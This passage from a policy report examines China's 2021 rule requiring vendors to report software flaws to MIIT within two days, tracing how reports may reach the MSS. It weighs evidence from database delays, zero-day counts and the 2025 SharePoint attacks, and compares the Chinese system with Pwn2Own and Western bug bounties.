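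Cary obtained a copy of the form. It has fields for the product, its manufacturer, the type of software, whether the flaw is already public and who else knows about it, as well as exact instructions on how to trigger the flaw. The sender can also upload proof-of-concept code, but even without it, the instructions spare a reader the work of finding the flaw.

In 2019, one of the centres that oversee the NVDB hired a security company, EverSec, to build a system that automatically checks flaws and scores their severity. The NVDB appears to use this system to label reports under its own naming scheme. Some users can see some of the reports, but Cary and Del Rosso could not establish who those users are. On the help page, every entry except an example was blurred.

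The NVDB does not publish flaws. The RMSV requires MIIT to share them with a notification centre at the MPS and with CNCERT/CC, whose partners include an office of the MSS. At least two bodies besides MIIT therefore learn of flaws that may have no patch.

Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows officials to use what they learn through cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity, and those who violate it face disciplinary action. Giving a vendor's report to a team that hacks foreign companies would seem to break this rule. But the punishment is internal, so outsiders would be unlikely to hear of a violation. Margin Research notes that Chinese law gives the state broad leeway in matters of national security, and officials could use that to justify an exception.

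The database is also a risk to China. Moussouris warned that any government that gathers unpatched flaws in one place gives its adversaries something valuable to steal. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the NVDB would learn how to attack products used all over China. She worried more that other countries would copy the requirement, and the European Union has since introduced its own reporting duty for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

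### How long the state knows before everyone else

A simple example shows how much the deadline helps an attacker. Cary and Del Rosso cite a Mandiant study of flaws from 2018 and 2019, which found that patches came out an average of nine days after the flaws were reported. The two later dates in the table assume that building an exploit takes 22 days, the median in the RAND data.

| Day | What happens |
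|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher tells the vendor about a flaw |
| 2 | The vendor reports it to MIIT |
| 9 | The vendor releases a patch |
| 24 | An agency that began work on day 2 has an exploit |
| 31 | An attacker who began by studying the patch has an exploit |

The state learns of the flaw at least seven days before there is a patch, and sooner if the vendor reports early. At these speeds, the agency finishes its exploit 15 days after the patch. It could then attack only users who had not updated, and its only advantage over other attackers would be a week's head start.

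Both averages are old, and newer conditions favour the attacker. Chinese groups have exploited some flaws within a day of disclosure. If an agency worked that fast after a flaw was reported to MIIT, it would have an exploit on day 3 and could use it for six days before any patch existed. Proof-of-concept code attached to the report would help it work that fast.

Vendors may also take longer than nine days to patch a flaw. The title of Mandiant's study refers to the time between "disclosure" and patch, and "disclosure" could mean the day a flaw became public rather than the day someone privately told the vendor. Vendors often take 30 to 90 days to patch a flaw after a private report. In that case, the state would know about the flaw 28 to 88 days before the patch, and even an agency that needed 22 days to build an exploit could use it as a zero-day.

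This applies only to reports that reach an agency with hackers and describe a flaw worth using. Most flaws are probably minor or affect products that no foreign target owns.

### Foreign companies

Linklaters concludes that the RMSV covers foreign companies' subsidiaries in mainland China but doesn't seem to apply to companies registered abroad. That leaves a large gap if a subsidiary in Beijing sells a product that engineers in California maintain. The engineers may learn of a flaw and patch it before anyone in Beijing knows. A cautious company could arrange its work so that this usually happens, though Chinese officials might not accept the arrangement.

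Some foreign companies comply. The NVDB's database for industrial control systems lists the companies that submit flaws in their own products, and Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign ones among them. They spoke to one foreign company whose local branch had decided to take part in order to follow Chinese law. The company was sending MIIT the flaws it found, but MIIT wasn't sending it reports of flaws that others had found in its products. It was also getting far fewer reports from Chinese researchers than before. This is one unnamed company's experience, so it may not be typical.

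Cary would be "astounded" if Microsoft were reporting everything as the rule intends, and suspects that the largest companies send as little as possible or claim not to have known about a flaw until they had patched it. Cary thinks Microsoft and Apple matter too much to the Chinese economy for regulators to force them to comply. Cary calls this a personal opinion, but if it's right, the state gets the least information from the companies whose products foreign governments and businesses use most. Smaller suppliers of industrial equipment may give the state more because they have less bargaining power.

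American companies also face US export controls on cybersecurity items, which the Commerce Department tightened in May 2022. According to Linklaters, the revised rule requires an American company to get a licence before it sends such items, or discloses flaws, to a Chinese body with ties to the government. MIIT is such a body. Getting a licence within two days of discovering a flaw would be very hard, so a company could end up breaking either the Chinese rule or the American one.

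Microsoft had warned that the licensing requirement would discourage cooperation on security, because companies would have to investigate their contacts before warning them. The department refused to change it, citing national security. Linklaters names no company that either government has punished because of this conflict. The American penalties include criminal prosecution, whereas China first issues a warning to a vendor that fails to report, so an American company forced to break one of the two rules would be safer breaking China's.

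A company might be able to satisfy both the Chinese rule and the American controls by reporting only the minimum, but it would want a lawyer's opinion first. The American controls are aimed at software, hardware and technology that could help someone carry out an attack. A short description of a flaw fits that category less clearly than working code does, and the Chinese form makes the code optional.

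### The defensive case for the rule

MIIT says the rule is meant to protect the country's cybersecurity and keep products and important networks running safely. News of a flaw spreads quickly through websites, the press and conferences, so the ministry argues that vendors must act before many users are harmed. It also says that some platforms that collect flaws had poor internal controls and published flaws without permission. The ministry began drafting the rule in 2019 and invited public comment that June.

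The rule addresses real weaknesses. Before 2021, a Chinese company could largely ignore a warning about its product. Now it must give people a way to report flaws, keep a record of the reports, fix the product and warn its customers. It must also alert the makers of faulty components, which should help other companies that use the same code.

The NVDB's mobile-app database also has a team that helps companies fix flaws they have left open too long, though it's unclear how long that is. Cary and Del Rosso are otherwise critical of the system, but they expect this help to improve the worst products, and note that China's app stores are notorious for bad software. The team's work could also let officials see a company's source code, which would help them find more flaws.

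Early detection may be the largest benefit. A security company that knows how a flaw works can program its products to detect attacks that exploit it, even if the vendor has not finished the patch. In the United States, security companies usually learn of a flaw when it receives a public identification number or when they see someone attacking their customers. If Chinese security companies can read the NVDB's reports, they can prepare sooner. Cary and Del Rosso call this a significant advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm that the companies have this access.

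Elsewhere in their study, they question why China wants the reports, arguing that a government can do little for defence in the nine days before a patch. But nine days is ample time to write a detection rule and distribute it to customers, and many patches take longer. Early access can help defenders as well as attackers, so collecting unpatched flaws is not by itself evidence of an offensive purpose.

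A better test of whether MIIT wants products repaired is whether it makes sure manufacturers hear about every flaw. The foreign company that Cary and Del Rosso interviewed received nothing back, and CNCERT/CC's database published fewer flaws after the rule took effect. In a project that MIIT started in 2021 to make connected cars safer, researchers sent new flaws to the ministry's vehicle database but did not have to tell the manufacturer. Some manufacturers did hear about flaws in their cars, but the record is patchy.

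## How reported flaws reach state hackers, and how strong the evidence is

The 2021 rule requires MIIT to share companies' reports with the police and CNCERT/CC, but not with the MSS, which probably has the most use for a flaw in Windows or a foreign firewall. However, an MSS office is a partner of CNCERT/CC, and the MSS also collects flaws from Chinese security companies through its own database.

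### CNCERT/CC's partners

CNCERT/CC runs the CNVD to warn defenders, much as the American government runs its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Before companies' reports began reaching it through MIIT, the CNVD relied on volunteers and three partner databases, which Cary and Del Rosso describe. Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran one for products used at schools and universities. The other two were Vulbox, a marketplace where companies paid researchers for flaws, and Bu Tian, a forum that the security company Qi An Xin ran.

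Under its charter, the CNVD distributes flaws to technical partners, which are supposed to use them to improve the security services they offer. The partners include:

- the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau;
- Topsec, the military contractor with links to the Anthem breach;
- Qi An Xin, which has invested in i-SOON;
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches how advanced hackers attack and how to stop them.

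A flaw can therefore go from a vendor to MIIT, then to CNCERT/CC and then to an MSS office, without the vendor dealing with an intelligence service. Cary told The Record it was as if the US government required companies to report flaws to CISA, its civilian cyber defence agency, and then told the CIA and the NSA to become CISA's partners.

The sharing duty and the list of partners are documented, but no outsider has seen a particular report reach the MSS this way. It is also unclear how much information the partners receive, and when. A partner could start building an exploit from the instructions for triggering the flaw in MIIT's form, but would learn little from only a product's name and a severity score. The CNVD promises its users advance warning, so some information probably reaches them before the public. But another 38 organisations help defenders use the data, and a purely defensive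 database would also need to share it widely.

Cary and Del Rosso argue that partners with ties to offensive hacking would be negligent if they did not use their access. That is a reasonable guess about an MSS office, but it is based on the office's motive.

Companies may also pass reported flaws from one system to the other. Cary and Del Rosso obtained membership lists for four of the five databases under MIIT's platform. Of the 103 companies listed, 48 also supply the MSS's database. Nobody has confirmed that members can read each other's reports, but if they can, any of the 48 could pass what it learned to the MSS.

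### The companies that supply the MSS

The MSS's database, the CNNVD, had 15 corporate suppliers in 2016 and 151 in 2023. It calls them "technical support units" and sorts them into three tiers. A tier-one company must:

- employ at least 20 people who look for flaws;
- submit at least 35 flaws a year, of which at least five must be critical on CVSS, a standard severity scale;
- warn the database of at least ten critical flaws that it sees attackers using;
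- respond quickly to requests for help or information.

Tiers two and three have lighter requirements. To estimate the programme's size, Cary and Del Rosso multiplied the minimum for each tier by the number of companies in it and added up the results. They arrived at 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

On average, each company needs about eight researchers, 13 flaws a year (1.6 per researcher) and roughly one critical flaw. Tier one requires five critical flaws, so most of the suppliers must have been below it. No more than 28 can have been in tier one, because 29 would have to supply 145 critical flaws, which is more than the total required of all the companies.

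Benincasa counted 29 tier-one companies in 2024, so the top tier had probably grown by then. They included Qihoo 360, Cyber Kunlun, Tencent and Ant Group, whose researchers are among the largest contributors to Western bug bounties. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) gives a lower tier-one quota of 20 flaws a year, three of them critical. The CNNVD has separate conditions for joining the programme and for staying in it, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, the ministry may have changed the quota.

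The totals are minimums only if every company meets its quota and no two companies submit the same flaw. Outsiders can't check either condition, because the CNNVD does not credit its suppliers. Companies can also exceed their quotas, so the real number could be much higher.

The quotas also do not show how many of the flaws would be useful to a spy. Some may be in Chinese products that no foreign target owns, and vendors may already be preparing patches for others. Severity scores are not a reliable guide to usefulness, because even a minor flaw can complete an exploit chain.

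Cary and Del Rosso think the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws for offensive use. This is likely because the 13th Bureau receives the flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso cite no document or witness describing such an evaluation.

The CNNVD programme has since grown to several hundred suppliers, according to 古 (2026), *国家信息安全漏洞库发布新一期名单 360获评核心级技术支撑单位*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In 2024 it added a core tier, which now has 11 members, above the other three. One member is Qihoo 360, which the article says continuously supplies "original" medium- and high-risk flaws, meaning flaws that its own staff found. The article also reports that Microsoft has thanked the company for its reports, so the MSS and Microsoft may be receiving some of the same flaws.

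Intrinsec's *China* describes how the French security company tested the CNNVD by submitting a fictitious flaw. On its form, the CNNVD asked for the complete steps of an attack and proof-of-concept code, and in its instructions it promised a larger reward for more complete information. The database's staff could tell a sender in less than 24 hours whether they had reproduced the flaw. Intrinsec thinks this confirms a malicious purpose.

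But bug bounty programs also ask for working demonstrations, reproduce them and pay more for good ones. Vendors need those details to write a patch, though, whereas a public warning database could work with much less. The form shows that the MSS can collect nearly finished exploits, but it doesn't show what the MSS does with them.

### From a report to an attack

No public source follows a single flaw from a compulsory report, or from a CNNVD supplier, into an attack. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones:

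| Step | What outsiders have seen | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor reports a flaw to MIIT | One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it does so | How many others comply |
| MIIT passes it to CNCERT/CC | The rule requires this | That it happens, and how soon |
| CNCERT/CC gives it to an MSS office or a contractor | The charter and the list of partners | That they get usable details before a patch |
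| A security company gives a flaw to the CNNVD | Supplier lists, quotas and Qihoo 360's record as a supplier | Which flaws, and whether the vendor knows |
| The MSS gives it to hackers | Nothing | The whole step |
| Hackers attack with it | Many attacks with zero-days | That any of those zero-days came from a report |

The i-SOON chats come closest to describing a handover to hackers, but the flaws they discuss came from the Tianfu Cup. Researchers have had to look for indirect signs that reported flaws also reach hackers, such as gaps in Chinese databases and changes in the number of Chinese attacks.

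### Late entries in the MSS's database

The best-known attempt is *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, a 2017 study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. It built on the company's *Chinese vulnerability reporting*, which compared 17,940 flaws that became public over two years and appeared in both China's CNNVD and the American NVD. The Chinese database was usually faster, taking 13 days on average to list a public flaw, compared with 33 for the NVD.

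Recorded Future then looked for exceptions and found 268 flaws that the NVD had listed within six days but the CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to list. About 43 percent of these were highly severe, compared with a third of all flaws, and the company calculated a 0.016 percent probability that this was chance. It concluded that the MSS was probably holding back dangerous flaws while it considered whether to use them.

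The problem with that calculation is that the NVD lists severe flaws faster than mild ones, so a sample of flaws it listed quickly will contain many severe ones even if the CNNVD ignores severity. Other results do not depend on this selection. Across all flaws, the CNNVD took about three days longer to list severe flaws than milder ones. In one batch that Cisco announced on a single day, the CNNVD took 42 days to list the mild flaws and 148 days to list the more serious ones.

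The company also examined 32 flaws that 15 Chinese espionage tools exploited. The NVD had listed 31 of them first, although the CNNVD normally listed flaws first 43 percent of the time. But when Recorded Future ran the same check on 13 flaws from tools of the Equation Group, hackers with links to the American NSA, the NVD had been first for 11. If the CNNVD treated the two sets of flaws alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Both databases had listed nearly all the flaws from the Chinese tools within six days, which would give the MSS little extra time.

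A flaw in Microsoft Office is the most suggestive single case. Microsoft patched it on 11 April 2017, but the CNNVD did not list it until 57 days later. During the delay, a suspected Chinese group used it against financial analysts in Russia and Central Asia. However, every flaw in the study was already public, so both victims and attackers could have read about this one in many other places. A late entry kept information only from people who relied on the CNNVD, most of them in China. The study cannot show that hackers got a secret flaw from the database.

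Later changes to the CNNVD strengthened Recorded Future's case. The company's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that by early 2018 the CNNVD had changed the original publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries to match or precede the NVD's. The CNNVD had also backdated 72 of 75 later entries that fitted the same pattern, which Recorded Future had not yet identified when it first published its findings. A sample of ordinary entries had not changed.

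Accidental errors would not follow this pattern, so somebody at the CNNVD almost certainly searched for the late entries and hid the delays. Recorded Future calls this tacit confirmation that the MSS had been evaluating flaws for attacks. But officials might also have wanted to hide that their database was slow, especially after a foreign company had accused them of espionage because of the delays.

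Intrinsec found a newer example involving a critical flaw that Fortinet, a firewall maker, disclosed around 9 February 2024. The flaw took more than 13 days to appear in the CNNVD, and its entry there had the same date as the American entry. Intrinsec thinks the most plausible explanation is that officials wanted to give Chinese hackers time to use the flaw. However, 9 February was the eve of the Chinese New Year, so CNNVD staff may have been on holiday.

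The database is also badly kept. Edwards's *Red Vulns Rising*, written for the security company Bitsight, examined about 15 years of entries in both Chinese databases. It found typing errors and impossible dates, which suggest that people enter much of the data by hand. It also found that the CNNVD now appears to list 84 percent of flaws within a week of CVE, the main international catalogue. That figure can't disprove the earlier delays, because it includes dates that the CNNVD has rewritten.

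### The missing industrial flaws

The CNVD's section for industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. Publication fell sharply in the summer and autumn of 2021, when the government announced the 48-hour rule and put it into effect.

Cary and Del Rosso reason that Chinese researchers kept finding industrial flaws. If the researchers now reported them to MIIT, and MIIT told the manufacturers, the manufacturers would patch them and the CNVD would publish them after a short delay. Since the CNVD did not publish them, Cary and Del Rosso conclude that manufacturers were probably not hearing about the flaws. The experience of the foreign company they interviewed fits this conclusion.

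The timing is good evidence that the rule changed what the CNVD published, but weaker evidence that manufacturers were not told about flaws. Industrial companies can be slow to patch, and the rule discourages publishing a flaw before there is a fix. Manufacturers may also have released patches that the CNVD did not record.

Part of the fall could come from a change in how staff label entries. The industrial section shows only the entries in the main CNVD database that are labelled as industrial, so it would empty if staff kept adding industrial flaws but stopped labelling them. Edwards found a 2024 entry in the CNVD for a flaw in Siemens software that controls industrial plants. One entry can't explain the loss of hundreds, but it shows that counting all industrial flaws in the main database would be a better test.

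Edwards found that the MSS's database, the CNNVD, began publishing fewer flaws without a CVE number nearly a year before the rule, while the CNVD slowed down only afterwards. The rule therefore can't explain every fall in Chinese publication. Nobody has shown that hackers used any of the missing industrial flaws. If MIIT didn't tell manufacturers about them, officials may have been careless rather than saving the flaws for an attack.

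### Counting zero-days before and after the rule

If reports were reaching hackers, Chinese groups should have used more zero-days after the rule took effect in September 2021. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022*, which Cary and Del Rosso cite, described such an increase and called it a "likely" result of the rule. Microsoft investigates many attacks on its own products, so its opinion deserves some weight. But the report covered less than a year under the rule, which Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge is too short to establish a trend.

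Later figures do not show a steady rise. The table shows how many zero-days Charrier and colleagues at Google traced to different kinds of attacker.

| Attackers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korean state groups | Not given | 5 | 0 |
| Groups that hack for money | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All zero-days, including untraced ones | 100 | 78 | 90 |

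With totals this small, the Chinese figure could vary by about three from year to year through chance alone, so the three results are compatible with a constant rate of about nine a year. They also start two years after the rule, so they can't show whether it caused a jump in 2021.

Attribution adds more uncertainty. Google firmly traced seven of the 2025 zero-days to Chinese groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. That leaves about three in the "likely" category. Google had suspects for only 42 of the year's 90 zero-days. If Chinese groups were behind a tenth of the other 48, their total of about ten would rise by almost half.

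There is no comparable figure for China in 2026 yet. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year, but does not divide them by country. Attackers had used 23 percent of these flaws by the day they were publicly listed, down from 29 percent in 2025. Early exploitation therefore did not surge overall, though China's share of it could have risen or fallen.

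### SharePoint and Microsoft's early warnings

In mid-May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a contest in Berlin. Microsoft prepared a patch for release on 8 July. At least three Chinese groups began exploiting the weakness on 7 July, according to The Wire China. Microsoft identified two of them as state hackers and said the third, which it suspected was based in China, had installed ransomware. Attackers targeted as many as 400 organisations, and the victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*.

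Suspicion fell on the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft uses the program to tell about 100 security companies about flaws before it releases patches, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Most partners get 24 hours' notice, and a smaller group gets up to two weeks. The Wire China found 19 Chinese companies on the program's partner list. Twelve of them also supply the MSS's database, including ten in tier one.

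A leak would explain why several groups attacked just before the patch. If it came from a partner with two weeks' notice, the attackers had time to prepare. A partner with only 24 hours' notice would have had to pass on the details almost immediately, and the attackers would have needed an exploit within hours. The Wire China does not specify which of the Chinese companies received the earlier warnings.

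The attackers could have learned of the flaw in other ways. Anyone who heard about the Berlin demonstration knew that SharePoint had a serious weakness, and had more than seven weeks to look for it. That is much longer than the three days between the 2021 Tianfu Cup and the first attacks on Exchange. Microsoft also normally releases patches on the second Tuesday of the month, so a group that already had the flaw could guess when it would lose its value. The three groups also didn't need separate leaks, because Chinese groups share exploits with each other.

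Microsoft investigated a possible leak and restricted the programme in July. A spokesman, David Cuddy, said the change affected companies in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Claims Journal (2025). Those companies will no longer receive proof-of-concept code. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from an American think tank, dates the public announcement to 20 August.

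The restriction is a sensible precaution, but Microsoft did not announce that it had found a leaker. The legal risk is also less clear than Cuddy's words imply. On the narrower reading of the Chinese rule, a security company has to report only flaws in its own products, not those it hears about from Microsoft. It may still report those too, and 12 of the 19 companies have a particular motive to do so, separate from the 48-hour rule, because they have an annual quota to meet at the MSS's database.

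In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for disclosing information about a major Windows flaw, after an investigation it described in *MAPP Update* (2012). The case shows that a partner can leak, but it happened nine years before the reporting rule and does not show that the state received the information. In 2021 Microsoft also investigated two unnamed Chinese partners after hackers broke into Exchange servers around the world.

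Excluding every Chinese company would have drawbacks. Microsoft has many customers in China, and their security providers would have less time to protect them. Adam Kozy, the former FBI specialist, told The Wire China that having Chinese partners also gives the United States more insight into what China can do, but he wanted consequences for partners that betray Microsoft's trust.

### Other explanations, and China's denials

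Chinese hackers can find zero-days without anyone reporting them. Microsoft's *Silk Typhoon targeting IT supply chain* (2025) describes a Chinese state group that develops its own exploits and used a zero-day in Ivanti's remote-access software in January 2025. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Cybersecurity Dive that China has a "significant zero-day development ecosystem" of companies, universities and government bodies. Chinese hackers would be dangerous even without the reporting rule, though it could add to the flaws they find.

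China may also have more state hackers than before, who would probably use more zero-days. Benincasa quotes Christopher Wray, then FBI director, as saying in 2023 that China's hacking programme was larger than those of all other major nations combined. AI is another possible cause. TrendAI (2026) found that Chinese groups used generative AI to improve their exploits in the first half of 2026, so any increase from now on will be even harder to attribute to the 2021 rule.

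Better detection can raise Google's zero-day count even if hackers' behaviour doesn't change. Charrier and colleagues note that in 2025 researchers more often recovered complete exploit chains, where previously they might have found only one of the flaws. Detection can also lag behind the attacks. Most of the network devices that Chinese groups favour can't run the security software that would catch an intruder, so the count probably misses some of the zero-days these groups use.

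Comparing vendors would separate these explanations better than yearly totals do. If reports to MIIT help hackers, Chinese groups should have shifted towards products whose makers comply with the rule, and should often attack between the report and the patch. More operators or better detection would not produce that pattern. Vendors know when they reported each flaw, but nobody has published such a comparison, and few companies would want to reveal that attacks on their customers followed their reports to a Chinese ministry.

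China's government denies involvement in the SharePoint attacks and says the reporting rule and the CNNVD protect the country's own networks. The denial is weak evidence, because a government using the flaws would also deny it. The defensive purpose is real, but the MSS can warn Chinese companies about some flaws and give others to its hackers. MIIT could make the official account more credible by publishing how many reports it receives, how quickly it tells manufacturers, and which agencies can read the details before a patch exists.

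## Bug bounties and public exploit contests outside China

Western exploit contests and bug bounties also reveal details of a flaw to people other than the vendor before a patch exists. But the finder reports the flaw voluntarily, usually for money, and the organisers have no standing duty to pass the details to a government. Pwn2Own is the easiest of these schemes to follow because its organisers publish their rules, payouts and results.

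### A Pwn2Own entry from registration to patch

The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, belongs to the security company Trend Micro and buys flaws year-round. For the October 2026 contest in Cork, it required entrants to have earned at least $15,000 by reporting flaws to it, though it could waive this requirement for up to ten registrations. Each entrant could attack at most five products, with a different exploit chain for each.

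The organisers of Pwn2Own Ireland drew lots the day before the contest to decide the order of attempts. There were more than 60 entries, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). Going late can reduce an entrant's winnings, because the first to break a product normally takes the prize, and the organisers may pay less for an exploit that uses a flaw somebody has already shown them.

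The entrant starts the exploit with one command and may not touch it again until it has worked. The entrant gets three tries within half an hour, each lasting up to ten minutes.

A successful entrant must immediately hand over the working exploit, recordings of the network traffic and a paper that explains every flaw and marks the faulty lines of code. An entrant who provides no paper is disqualified. If the vendor or the organisers already knew of one of the flaws (a "collision"), the payment can be reduced. The exploit becomes Trend Micro's property.

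The organisers then privately send the vendor the technical details. The vendor has 120 days to release a patch, so companies whose products were hacked in Cork have until early February 2027. If a vendor doesn't reply, according to Zero Day Initiative's *FAQs*, the organisers send a reminder after five working days, try other channels such as a national computer emergency team after ten, and may publish a notice after fifteen.

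After a vendor releases a patch, the Zero Day Initiative publishes its own account of the flaw and credits the finder. If the vendor misses the deadline without a good reason, the initiative publishes a limited warning with advice on protection, according to its *Disclosure Policy*.

In the meantime, Trend Micro earns its return on the prize money. Its engineers write filters that block attacks on the flaw and encrypt the filters so that customers cannot work out what the flaw is. The company says its customers have this protection an average of 115 days before the rest of the industry (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). This is a marketing figure, but it suggests that many vendors use most of their 120 days.

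Such long waits matter because a vendor that complies with China's 48-hour rule would have to report a flaw shown at Pwn2Own to MIIT long before releasing a patch. If the patch took 115 days, Chinese officials would know about the flaw for 16 weeks before the public did. China can therefore keep its own researchers away from Pwn2Own and still learn what other countries' researchers show there.

The Zero Day Initiative promises never to resell flaws or use them offensively, but it cannot control what happens after it reports a flaw to the vendor. For example, Chinese groups began attacking the SharePoint flaw demonstrated at the 2025 Berlin contest the day before Microsoft's patch was due.

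### Reporting to a vendor or through a platform

A bounty report needs no audience or travel. Apple takes reports directly, while many other vendors use a platform such as HackerOne. A typical report through a platform goes like this:

1. The researcher reads the vendor's terms, which list the products it will pay for and the methods it allows. The vendor usually promises not to take legal action against people who keep to them.
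2. The researcher sends a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.
3. Staff at the platform or the vendor try the steps and check whether anyone has reported the flaw before.
4. The vendor decides how serious the flaw is and what to pay.
5. The vendor patches it and decides whether the researcher may publish.

Vendors have more power on bug bounty platforms than at Pwn2Own. HackerOne and Bugcrowd work for vendors, whereas the Zero Day Initiative buys a flaw before telling the vendor, according to TechTarget. A platform would risk losing a client if it published a flaw against the client's wishes.

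Platform staff can also misuse the reports they handle. In 2022 HackerOne disclosed that it had dismissed an employee who used researchers' reports to claim bounties.

### What flaws earned in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Apple announced higher maximum awards. The table compares them with the prizes for an iPhone 17 at Pwn2Own a year later.

| Attack on an iPhone | Apple's old maximum | Apple's new maximum | Pwn2Own, October 2026 |
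|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million | $300,000, through WhatsApp |
| Remote, after one click | $250,000 | $1 million | $300,000, through the browser |
| By radio from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million | $300,000 |
| On a locked phone in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 | $75,000, through the USB port |

SecurityWeek reports that bonuses can raise Apple's top award to $5 million, for example if the exploit also defeats Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of being spied on. Apple pays $1,000 for minor flaws, according to SC Media's *Apple ups RCE flaw bug bounty to $2 million*.

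Few researchers earn close to the maximum payout. Apple paid over $35 million to more than 800 people in the programme's first five years, according to BetaNews' *Apple doubles its top bug bounty payout to $2 million*. That is at most about $44,000 each on average, or less than $9,000 a year. Some awards reached $500,000, so the typical researcher probably earned much less than the average.

Pwn2Own's totals come from Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, Childs's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), and Gibson.

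| Event | Prize money | Zero-days | Average per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, May 2025 | $1,078,750 | 28 | $38,500 |
| Ireland, October 2025 | $1,024,750 | 73 | $14,000 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | $1,298,250 | 47 | $27,600 |
| Ireland, October 2026 | $1,262,000 | 98 | $12,900 |

The number of flaws grew faster than the prize money at both events. The averages understate what a good exploit earns, because one exploit may use several flaws and the Irish event includes many targets with small prizes, such as printers. The Berlin average for 2026 is close to the $27,500 per flaw that China's Matrix Cup paid in 2024 if it gave out its whole prize fund, so the Matrix Cup's average does not suggest that its flaws were unusually minor.

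The most valuable target at Pwn2Own in Cork was Google's Pixel 10 phone. Exploits against it earned $560,000, or 44 percent of the total (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). Ikotas Labs, the first Japanese team to win the contest overall, took $300,000 of the $560,000.

If nobody tried to hack a Pixel in 2022 and 2023 because Chinese teams were absent, teams from elsewhere have now filled at least part of the gap.

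### A researcher's choice

A researcher outside China with an exploit chain that takes over an iPhone after one click could report it to Apple, show it at Pwn2Own or sell it to a broker that resells exploits to governments. They can't be paid twice, because Pwn2Own rejects or pays less for flaws that the vendor already knows about, and its organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, requires exclusive rights.

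A simple way to compare the options is to multiply each price by the chance of getting paid, then subtract the expected cost of legal trouble. The broker's price below is the $1.5 million that resellers offered around 2018. The percentages and the $2 million cost of a prosecution and a ruined career are guesses.

| | Apple's bounty | Pwn2Own | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
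| Chance of payment | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Expected payment | $500,000 | $180,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Expected legal cost | $0 | $0 | 10% of $2 million = $200,000 |
| Expected value | $500,000 | $180,000 | $850,000 |

If a researcher reports an exploit chain to Apple, the company might already know one of the flaws or consider the chain less serious than the researcher does. At Pwn2Own, another contestant might go first or the exploit might crash on the day. A broker might pay in instalments and stop if Apple releases a patch.

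On these numbers the broker's offer is better, but different assumptions could change the result. Apple's bounty would be the better choice if either the researcher thought the chance of legal trouble was above 27.5 percent or Apple were more than 85 percent likely to pay in full. A vendor can therefore compete with brokers by paying reliably as well as by raising its bounties.

Apple has moved in that direction with Target Flags, markers in its software that a researcher captures to prove how far an exploit got, as in a capture-the-flag contest. Apple can use them to confirm an award before it has a patch.

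The calculation leaves out conscience, which is the deciding factor for many people. A broker's customer may use the exploit against a journalist or a dissident, and the seller will probably never know. It also leaves out reputation, since people who sell to brokers usually have to keep quiet and can't use the exploit to get a better job. And most flaws aren't worth millions to anyone, so a $20,000 contest prize may be the best offer available for an office printer exploit.

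If the researcher lived in Shanghai, China's 2021 rule would let them report the flaw to Apple, but not give it to any other foreign person or organisation before it is public, including foreign brokers and Pwn2Own's organisers. On the same assumptions, Apple's bounty would still be worth $500,000, more than the Tianfu Cup's entire 2026 prize fund of $140,000.

A Chinese agency or contractor that wanted the exploit would therefore have to beat Apple's offer, or rely on loyalty, pressure or an order from the researcher's employer. This may help explain why the number of identifiable Chinese reports to Apple, Microsoft and Google did not fall after the teams stopped competing abroad. But this assumes that researchers can choose who gets the exploit, and a security company that must supply flaws to the MSS's database every year might decide for them.

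American rules could also keep some Chinese teams out of Pwn2Own. The Zero Day Initiative's ban on researchers who live in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria does not cover China, but its contest rules exclude anyone on a US list of denied or barred persons. Qihoo 360, which has been on the US export blacklist since 2020, might therefore have trouble entering even if Beijing allowed it.

### Who gets a copy in China

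China also has bug bounties, which can look much like Western ones to a researcher. The marketplace Vulbox works much like HackerOne. Cary and Del Rosso describe a forum, Bu Tian, where users also help victims recover from attacks and can enter a yearly contest, the Bu Tian Cup. Large companies such as Tencent and Qihoo 360 also accept vulnerability reports through their own security response centres.

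Bug bounties outside China differ from Chinese ones mainly in who receives the reports. Vulbox and Bu Tian both pass reports to the CNVD, so when a company pays for a report on Vulbox, the flaw it describes may also reach an intelligence service.

| Where the researcher reports | Who learns of the flaw through the programme | Who else may learn of it before a patch |
|---|---|---|
| A Western vendor | The vendor | MIIT, if the vendor follows the Chinese rule |
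| HackerOne | The vendor and often platform staff | MIIT, if the vendor follows the Chinese rule |
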